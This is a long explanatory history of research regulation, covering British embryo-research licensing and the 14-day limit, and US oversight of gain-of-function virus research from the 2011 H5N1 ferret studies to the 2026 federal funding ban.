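Fertility treatment grew faster than knowledge about it. In 1979 the board urged the government to collect and publish results from clinics around the world. In a 1989 report, the Institute of Medicine blamed the effective ban on federal money for pushing clinical practice to the limit of its scientific foundations. In 1992 Congress required clinics to report their success rates, but not to get a federal licence. According to Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*, the President's Council on Bioethics was still asking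 in 2004 for studies of how children conceived through assisted reproduction fared.

It is hard to say how much difference federal funding would have made. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe produced the first IVF birth without a grant from Britain's Medical Research Council, which turned them down in 1971. But federal money would have come with conditions on consent, study design and reporting. By withholding it, the government gave up its main influence over IVF, which spread anyway.

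### A British authority without legal power

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and a 14-day limit on that research, enforced by criminal law. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

Parliament was more hostile to embryo research than the committee. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have stopped it, though the bill later ran out of time. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority* records that the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985.

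The Authority wrote guidelines based on Warnock's proposals, including the 14-day limit. To get a licence, a clinic or laboratory had to have a local ethics committee and send in details of its staff, methods and plans. Members of the Authority, who included lay people as well as doctors and scientists, then visited the site and issued a licence if they were satisfied. The Authority listed approved centres in its annual reports.

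These licences had no legal force, and a doctor could carry on without one. Ian Craft, who ran a private IVF clinic in London, openly disputed the Authority's guideline that doctors should normally transfer no more than three embryos at once. The Authority could not fine him or close his clinic, only withhold its approval. The government avoided close involvement. A minister told Parliament in 1986 that the health department had "noted with interest" the Authority's first report, according to Hansard (1986).

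The Authority was also close to the people it oversaw. The Medical Research Council funded the Authority out of its own government grant (Hansard, 1985), and a Hansard answer five weeks later lists embryo research under way at the Council's own units. The Authority adopted the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days of development, which critics saw as a way to make the research sound less troubling.

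Clinics and laboratories still had good reasons to cooperate. The Medical Research Council controlled grants, and the Royal College influenced doctors' standing among their colleagues. Parliament might also ban embryo research, and a scandal at one clinic could have ended it at every laboratory. In late 1987 the government published plans for legislation that would let MPs choose between licensing the research and in effect prohibiting it. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* reported that, judging by earlier votes, four in five MPs thought an embryo should have all the rights of a human being.

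The bill contained both versions of the clause, and in April 1990 MPs chose licensing by 364 votes to 193. The Authority's record probably helped, since supporters could point to five years of inspections. But scientists and patients had also campaigned hard, and researchers had just shown that they could test embryos for serious inherited diseases before pregnancy. Nobody can confidently separate these influences. The voluntary system worked as a stopgap before a law that everyone expected, so its five years are weak evidence that such a system would last if no law were coming.

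### The statutory regulator

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which took over licensing in August 1991. The Act made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, punishable by up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit carries up to ten years, and the HFEA cannot license it.

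Parliament also made the HFEA more independent of the profession. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors or embryo researchers, and people with those backgrounds must make up less than half of the other members. However, clinics pay most of the HFEA's costs through fees, which protects it from budget cuts but gives it some financial interest in their success.

Two governments have tried to get rid of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). In 2006 the UK government proposed to merge it into a larger Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos, but gave up after a parliamentary committee objected. The coalition elected in 2010 planned to divide its work among other regulators, then dropped the idea in 2013 after a public consultation. *Time-Line in HFEA Developments and Regulatory Challenges* (Agrawal, Burt and Homburg, 2013) describes the authority's "increasing insecurity"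 in those years. British ministers had to win Parliament's consent and defend their plans in public, whereas a single office had been able to close the American board.

### Why 14 days?

The Act forbids keeping an embryo in culture after the primitive streak appears, or for more than 14 days, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms around day 14 and marks the future axis of the body. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is debatable whether it is yet one individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel anything.

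These facts point to a stage of development, but people who think an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation do not accept that the stage matters. Warnock never claimed that the exact number had a deep moral basis. She wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce from records, because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her.

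For decades the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Chinese researchers later grew monkey embryos for 20 days and then 25, which suggests that human embryos could also develop well beyond 14. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, wrote in a 2026 briefing for Parliament that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, whereas their technique would previously have failed before then.

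Until May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, prohibited growing human embryos in culture for more than 14 days. It then removed the prohibition without setting a new maximum, and called for public discussion in each country. Under the new guidelines, a specialist committee may consider individual projects where the public broadly supports longer culture and the law allows it.

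This did not change what British laboratories could do. It mattered more in the United States, where no federal law limits how long a privately funded laboratory may grow an embryo. In much of the country the 14-day limit had rested on guidelines like the society's, which a scientific society can change without asking anyone outside it.

### The British proposals for a longer limit

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Under its proposal, any project going beyond 14 days would have to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001 and revised the whole Act in 2008, but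 the limit was still 14 days in December 2026.

Supporters of a longer limit point to the third and fourth weeks, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes and the first organs begin to form. Scientists can rarely observe this stage, and failures during it can cause miscarriage and serious congenital conditions. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, adds that the limit discourages researchers from projects that come anywhere near 14 days, so patients' donated embryos are not used as fully as they could be.

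The best argument for keeping the 14-day limit is that it was part of a bargain. People who disliked embryo research tolerated it because scientists accepted a clear stopping point. If that point moves as soon as scientists can reach it, the next one will be less believable. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, argues that the public hears about the likely benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Some people who accept the present law also want more research on the first 14 days before anyone extends the limit, a view that the HFEA acknowledged but decided against.

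Public opinion does not settle the matter. The Nuffield Council drew on public discussions that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. The participants had time to hear evidence but may have been swayed by how the organisers presented it. The campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" to related proposals in an earlier consultation, but people with strong views are the most likely to answer consultations, so the responses are a poor guide to public opinion.

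Whether the 14-day limit is outdated depends on its purpose. NIH's early containment rules guarded against a physical hazard, so they needed to change when evidence showed that the hazard was small. The primitive streak, however, still appears when it did in 1984, and better culture media don't change an embryo's moral status. But the limit once blocked almost no useful research, and it now blocks research that might prevent real suffering. That is a good reason for Parliament to reconsider the limit, though keeping it would be a legitimate choice and not just neglect.

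The Act's omissions are stronger evidence of ossification. Scientists can now grow, without an egg or sperm, structures from stem cells that imitate parts of early development. The Act was not written for these embryo models, and the 14-day limit does not clearly apply to them. In July 2024 the University of Cambridge and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code under which a committee reviews such work, an arrangement similar to the one the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up for embryos in 1985.

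## The pauses on gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2017

In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop some of their own gain-of-function experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute was over experiments that could make a virus more contagious or more deadly. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider set of these experiments. The funding pause lasted three years, though the government had expected to settle the matter within one.

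### Two studies of bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, and those who catch it have nearly always been in contact with infected birds. By early 2012 it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Scientists did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

In 2011 two research groups with NIH funding found that it could. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Each group produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu spreads in people. Both groups wanted to learn whether a pandemic strain could arise in nature, so that health officials could watch for it.

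The results caused alarm because someone might use the published methods to make such a virus, and because it might escape from a laboratory. Fouchier added to the alarm by calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). By then both experiments were finished and the papers were with *Science* and *Nature*, so the immediate question was whether to publish them.

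### The board that had to advise

The US government put that question to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board grew out of a National Research Council committee led by Gerald Fink of MIT, which considered in 2002 and 2003 how to reduce the threat of bioterrorism without holding back biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* dates the board's charter to March 2004. Its first 24 members joined in June 2005.

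The NSABB is a federal advisory committee that gives advice "as requested", according to HHS's *NSABB Charter 2016* (2016). It cannot stop an experiment or a publication. In 2007 it recommended a review process for "dual-use research of concern", legitimate research whose results others could directly misuse to cause harm. The government did not adopt such a process until March 2012, in the middle of the H5N1 dispute. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the new policy would have caught both bird flu studies at the proposal stage. If the government had acted on the board's advice sooner, it might have prevented the emergency the board was then handling.

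### Advice to withhold, then advice to publish

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that members spent hundreds of hours on conference calls over two months. In December 2011 they agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that someone would need to repeat the work. HHS passed this recommendation to the journals as a request. The journals were willing to comply if the government found a way to share the details with scientists who had a legitimate need for them.

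The board's members defended the recommendation in *Science* the following month. They called it unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the situation to Asilomar. Their article was reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers, journal representatives and officials from countries with H5N1. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up the planned system for sharing the details selectively, and that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. They preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the work to the public.

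HHS called the NSABB back on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers, along with unpublished data and a classified security briefing. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement. The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so neither would be of immediate use to someone planning harm. They also expected the results to help health officials track dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The minority thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared as lethal as the natural one, and doubted that surveillance systems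 could make much use of the results soon.

NIH endorsed the new advice in April. The Dutch government, which, unlike the NSABB, had legal power, used export-control law to delay Fouchier's revised paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Was the March meeting tilted?

Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH in April 2012 that its staff had planned the meeting in a way "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. He also complained that the board heard from nobody in frontline H5N1 control, and that the security briefing ignored the danger from careless laboratories. He did not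 allege a sinister motive, only a wish to get the government out of a dilemma. (Osterholm's own centre at the University of Minnesota publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports the same central charge for *Nature*.)

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected the charge point by point. In her letter, summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its verdict on the old ones. She said that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that she could find no comment on it from Osterholm. She added that a senior WHO official and an Agriculture Department official had attended to represent surveillance and control.

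The new information probably changed minds. Osterholm himself switched to supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper, which is hard to attribute to an agenda he distrusted. The December advice had also depended on a system for sharing details that proved unworkable. The charge of capture fails Carpenter and Moss's tests because nobody has shown that NIH officials intended the result.

Osterholm still had a good point about how the meeting was organised. NIH had paid for both studies, and it ran the board's staff and chose the speakers, so even a fair meeting would have been open to suspicion. The board had no independent staff who could have organised it instead.

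### The scientists' moratorium

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary moratorium in *Science* and *Nature*. It covered research likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the viruses that had already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue.

The moratorium paused the researchers' laboratory work but did not cover publication, although the NSABB had been discussing a moratorium on communicating such results.

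CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Paul Keim, the NSABB's chairman, promoted the pause with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Fouchier acknowledged they feared the government might otherwise step in. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded both studies, said that researchers worried about an open-ended halt and that 60 days was a reasonable start. Osterholm welcomed the moratorium but thought it far too short for an international plan.

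A WHO meeting in February 2012 asked the researchers to continue their moratorium until the authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers kept it in place. After almost eight months, three leading flu researchers argued that work should resume wherever governments had met those conditions. On 23 January 2013, the original signatories and one more scientist declared the moratorium over.

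The scientists who ended the moratorium said that researchers should resume only with the approval of their governments and institutions, in countries that had decided on safety rules. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) lists the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the rest of the European Union as ready. Canada allowed the work only at the highest level of containment, and Japan and the United States had not finished reviewing their rules. Fouchier planned to restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund, and Kawaoka had to wait.

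No breach of the moratorium came to light, but, as in 1974, nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. At the March 2012 meeting Fouchier mentioned a further finding about transmission that was not in his paper, but he could have made it before the moratorium began in January. The signatories also had a practical reason to comply. NIH and other US agencies were the field's main funders and had promised to observe the moratorium in the research they conducted or funded, so anyone who broke it would have offended them.

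The moratorium's weakness was how it ended. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end it "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature*, which had published one of the disputed papers, agreed in an editorial that such an analysis was still missing. The signatories had said they wanted time to explain their work and to let governments review their policies, and they themselves judged when enough of this had been done.

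In February 2013 HHS issued a framework for funding this kind of H5N1 research, and in August it added H7N9, another bird flu that had begun killing people in China. A proposal now needed approval from HHS as well as NIH and had to meet seven requirements. Epstein considers the most important to be that the virus could arise through natural evolution, because a virus that would never arise naturally can threaten people only through the research itself. Two others were that the research question mattered greatly to public health and that there was no safer way to answer it.

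### Laboratory accidents and rival petitions

In 2014 government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had sent out live anthrax samples they believed were inactivated. Someone found vials of smallpox virus that the government should have destroyed or moved 35 years earlier. A sample of a mild bird flu strain had become contaminated with H5N1. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they happened at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where safety should have been among the best in the country. If those laboratories could make such mistakes, so could one holding a virus that spread easily between people.

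Scientists then organised on both sides. The Cambridge Working Group called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer methods. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. Its members, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also argued that risk-benefit analysis was difficult because nobody can foresee the results of basic research.

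That last argument has some merit, but it applies to the risks as much as to the benefits. If nobody can estimate either, the claim that the work is worth doing is no better supported than the claim that it isn't.

### The federal funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would release no new money for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread between them through the air. It did not cover tests of natural viruses unless those tests were likely to have the same effect.

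The pause applied to every federal agency, but it did not bind all federally funded work. In questions and answers issued that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that work under existing contracts had stopped, while work under existing grants was "subject to a voluntary pause", so researchers who already had grants could lawfully have continued.

NIH at first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to 14 institutions. These projects were a small part of the field, since Fauci's institute alone had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. Fouchier received stop-work orders, and Kawaoka suspended approved H5N1 transmission studies.

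An agency head could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Within two months NIH had let seven projects continue, five on a mouse model of MERS and two on influenza, according to CIDRAP News' *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives NIH director Francis Collins's final count of 21 projects stopped by the pause (the earlier figure of 18 was preliminary), 10 of which later received money through exemptions.

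Nearly half the projects were therefore exempted from a pause that was supposed to allow only urgent exceptions. Judging by the MERS cases, the exemptions were probably correcting the pause's definition as well as meeting emergencies. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University and a frequent critic of risky virus research, told NPR (2014) that it seemed reasonable to end the pause on coronavirus work because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in people. That is a reason to think the definition was too broad, and it has little to do with urgency.

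NIH also decided which of its own projects the definition covered. It ruled that a grant supporting coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Critics contested that ruling after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

### What the risk-benefit study could and could not settle

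During the pause, the NSABB was to advise on the design of a risk-benefit study and then recommend how the government should evaluate proposals. The board approved its plan for the study in May 2015. NIH hired a private firm, Gryphon Scientific, which spent eight months on the work and produced about 1,000 pages.

*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presented the results to the board in January 2016. Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents numerically, assessed the risk of theft and misuse with a mixture of numbers and judgement, and examined the benefits separately. The study had no common scale for comparing the risks with the benefits, so it could inform a decision about whether the research was worthwhile but could not settle the question.

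Gryphon's risk estimates were also comparative, measuring how much risk a modified virus added to that of working with the natural virus. An official can't judge from a ratio alone whether a risk is acceptable. A modified strain with ten times the risk of the natural one may be tolerable if the original risk is tiny, but may not be if the original risk is already worrying.

An absolute estimate would have needed good records of how often laboratories have accidents, and these don't exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that reporting rules vary between institutions and that nobody collects all the reports in one place. Some researchers conclude that such assessments can't settle the question, while others answer that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely assess risk with incomplete data. The second group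 is right that an imperfect estimate can still help, for instance in identifying the most dangerous experiments. The NSABB took that approach to its next task.

### The board's advice and the 2017 framework

On 24 May 2016 the NSABB met to finalise its recommendations. It proposed extra review for a small class of research, which it defined by the result. A project would qualify if scientists could reasonably expect it to produce a pathogen that was both:

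- likely to be highly transmissible and to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and
- likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death.

The starting organism did not matter, whereas the 2014 pause had named three viruses and so would not have covered the same kind of work on any other virus. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein answers that a review held after the dangerous virus exists would come too late.

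Any such project would also have to satisfy eight principles. The pathogen had to be one that could arise naturally, the potential benefit to society had to justify the risk, and there had to be no safer method that would work as well. The principles also covered the laboratory's competence, continuing oversight and ethics.

The White House issued guidance based on this advice on 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. Under the guidance, each department could resume funding only after it had set up its own review process. HHS set up its process on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted its pause the same day.

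Under the HHS framework, scientific reviewers first judge whether a proposal is sound. If the work might create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" (the new name for the kind of virus the board had described), the funding agency sends the proposal to a group of officials and experts at the department. The agency cannot fund the project if the group refuses it, but can still decline to fund a project the group approves.

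The board's advice became looser in some respects on the way:

| Subject | NSABB, May 2016 | Final policy, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the pathogen | Must be able to arise by natural processes | Must be a credible source of a future human pandemic |
| Surveillance and vaccine work | Usually needs no extra review, but does if it creates a qualifying pathogen | Exempt |
| The eight principles | Must all be satisfied | HHS reviewers "consider" them with other relevant factors |

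The first change has a sensible rationale, since a future pandemic might come from an engineered virus. The exemption for surveillance is harder to defend because, as Inglesby objected, a dangerous new strain is equally dangerous whatever its makers wanted it for.

CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports mixed reactions to the framework. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and leading critic of the research, called it "a small step forward". He thought applicants could easily pass the test about safer methods, because only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether a particular strain could become transmissible. Inglesby would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. Collins thought little had changed, and described the new policy as a way of "regularizing the process" of case-by-case approval. HHS reviewed only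 four proposals in the framework's first seven years.

### Who could end each pause

| | Scientists' moratorium | Federal funding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 20 January 2012 | 17 October 2014 |
| Whom it restrained | The signatories, whoever funded them | Federal agencies and researchers seeking their money |
| Planned length | 60 days | Under one year |
| Actual length | One year | Three years and two months at HHS |
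| Who could end it | The signatories | The government, and from 2017 each department for its own funding |
| What had to happen first | The signatories had to judge that its aims had been met in enough countries | The government had to adopt a new policy after a public review |

Either pause could end without anyone showing that the research was safe or that its benefits exceeded its risks. The government's condition was still more demanding than the signatories', because outsiders could see whether a policy existed, read it and criticise it. It was largely a matter of opinion whether the signatories' aims had been met, and the people with the strongest opinions wanted to resume the research.

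Delay also affected the two conditions differently. The 60-day moratorium would have expired if the signatories had not extended it, but the funding pause had no expiry date, so each delay kept the money frozen. The government had allowed six months for the board's advice and three for the policy, and each took about nineteen months. Researchers whose projects were on hold had good reason to press for a decision, but they could not end the pause themselves.

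The voluntary moratorium covered Fouchier's work in the Netherlands whether or not NIH was paying for it, which the funding pause could not do. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the restriction should extend to privately funded research, but that would have needed a new law or new regulations under an existing one. Only HHS set up the required review process, so the 2014 pause remained in force for other departments after NIH had lifted its own, as Epstein notes.

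## Gain-of-function oversight from 2017 to the federal funding ban of 2026

### P3CO in practice

HHS called its new review process P3CO, after the White House guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" that required it. NIH had referred only four projects by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. None went ahead as first proposed. Researchers made three acceptable by modifying them or removing parts, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

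It is harder to tell whether the HHS reviewers saw the right proposals. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided which outside proposals needed HHS review. Researchers could then go through the review, change or drop the part that required it, or submit a new proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS published no figures on projects that dropped out after referral. Four referrals could therefore mean that such research is rare, that the definition was narrow, or that scientists redesigned their experiments to avoid a delay.

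HHS did not publish the reviewers' assessments either, or identify the reviewers or their specialties. It said confidentiality allows candid criticism of a proposal. Publication could also expose a dangerous method or let a rival steal an idea. These are good reasons to keep a proposal secret, but they don't apply to the reviewers' fields of expertise or the number of projects they turned down.

In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define its terms more consistently and tell the public about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not made either change. GAO reported in 2026 that HHS agencies were already sending the White House some of the information they withheld from the public, including the risks they had identified in particular projects and the precautions taken. FDA officials said they were not required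 to publish it.

### The dispute over the Wuhan grant

The most bitter argument about P3CO concerned a grant that was never reviewed under it. In 2014 NIH funded a bat coronavirus project by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, with some of the work done at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment, researchers gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of eight others. Coronaviruses use these proteins to attach to cells, and the altered virus could infect human cells.

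Critics argued that the 2014 funding pause should have stopped this work and that HHS should later have reviewed it under P3CO. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH had already decided that the pause did not apply to the grant, and it reportedly concluded that P3CO did not apply either.

The two sides disagreed partly over what to compare. An altered virus may do nothing its parent could not, but it is still a new virus whose behaviour nobody has observed. NIH's reading of the rules was defensible, but NIH was judging its own grant, and P3CO did not require any outside body to check whether a project had been correctly excluded from review.

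Whether laboratory research caused the COVID-19 pandemic remains unresolved. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause, while the Democratic minority considered both such an accident and a natural origin plausible. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research, but one of the eight experts it interviewed thought the pandemic had resulted from such research "beyond a reasonable doubt".

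### A replacement that never took effect

The government had meanwhile asked the NSABB to review P3CO and consider whether the policy covered the right research, how to balance security against openness, and whether to combine it with the separate policies on dual-use research. The board's report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, came out in March 2023.

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a single policy to replace the older ones. It divided research into two categories:

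- Category 1 was dual-use research of concern. The new policy extended it to every microbe and toxin on the federal list of "select agents", which laboratories must register to possess. The university and the funding agency would oversee this work.
- Category 2 was research that would make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or better able to overcome existing immunity, so that it might seriously threaten public health or national security. The resulting pathogen also had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause at least moderate disease. The funding agency's parent department would review this work too.

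The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave universities a year to prepare. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out that institutions had already written plans and procedures to comply with the policy. Two days after the order, NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it.

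The deadline for a replacement fell on 2 September 2025. OSTP approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The suspensions of 2025

The executive order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 said NIH would refuse new applications for such work. In June, NIH ended its support for the foreign projects and suspended the rest, according to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers. Scientists also had to check their current projects for any work that might qualify.

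NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on why the new American rules are controversial. That was nearly twice as many as in the 2014 pause. Tuberculosis differs greatly from the viruses that started this dispute, since it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. The suspensions also stopped some antibody research that did not directly involve a pathogen.

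### What the 2026 policy prohibits

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research on a biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
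4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct

The ban applies if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. Without the second condition, the ban would cover much ordinary microbiology, which often changes a microbe in one of these ways. The policy's examples of these consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

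Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome may receive funding after a review. This means that experts in the field should expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. The policy does not define the "substantial risk" that leads to an outright ban, so a scientist may not know whether a project is banned or eligible for review.

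The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. Its opening states that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says to weigh the value of future drugs and vaccines against the harm. If officials weigh benefits when deciding whether a project is dangerous gain-of-function research, the ban is closer to a case-by-case review than its title suggests. If they don't, the ban could block work towards the medical products that the policy promises to protect.

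The ban is much stricter than the 2017 P3CO rules, which let HHS review experiments like the 2011 bird flu studies and decide to fund them. Making a dangerous bird flu virus able to spread between mammals would now fall under the fourth outcome and probably the fifth. If the work also met the test of harm to society, no reviewer could approve it for federal funding.

### How a proposal moves through the new system

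Before applying for federal money, the scientist in charge must state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially so, or neither. The university must confirm this statement, and an official it has appointed must certify the application. If the project may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist and a university review committee of at least five qualified members analyse its risks and benefits.

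If an agency wants to fund a "potential" project, it sends a fuller assessment and a safety plan to a single government-wide review body. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. It makes sure that the work does not meet the definition of dangerous research, and it can suggest changes to the experiments. The funding agency makes the final decision.

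After a project is funded, the university committee must review it at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

Although the policy calls the new body an "independent third-party" reviewer, the funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it alongside outside experts. It is still more open than the HHS group because it must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report each year on its recommendations.

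It also partly addresses the problem with the Wuhan grant. The body may audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their research is not dangerous, so someone other than the funder can look at projects left out of review. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any.

A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies must also state in every award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which could help the government bring a fraud case over a false statement. These penalties are much more credible than P3CO's, but they also apply to a failure to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had expected. A careful university may respond by discouraging any project that comes close to breaking the rules.

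### The limit to federal money

A company that takes no federal money can still do everything on the list unless another law forbids it. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to follow equivalent procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later, but this is a weak threat to a company that has no plans to apply. The private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific, the firm that carried out the earlier risk-benefit study.

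A university that receives federal life-science money must also check all its research against the policy's definitions, whoever funds it, and report once a year any privately funded work that meets them. But the government only encourages the university to stop that work. According to a footnote in the policy, "additional statutory action is required" to end it everywhere.

In 2025 members of Congress introduced bills for a permanent board that would vote on federal funding for high-risk research. Such a board would have a firmer legal basis than a White House policy, which the next president can replace, as Trump did with the 2024 policy. But like those policies, the bills deal only with federal funding, so the board would not control private research.

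### Tuberculosis under three sets of rules

Suppose a university laboratory wants to make tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug so it can study how resistance develops. The three policies would treat the project differently.

| Policy | What it covers | Likely result for the tuberculosis project |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pathogens that are likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible, with wide and uncontrollable spread | No review by the department |
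| 2024, never in force | Dual-use research on certain agents; enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Probably no review by the department |
| 2026 | Any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious | Banned, sent for review or unaffected, depending on how officials judge the consequences |

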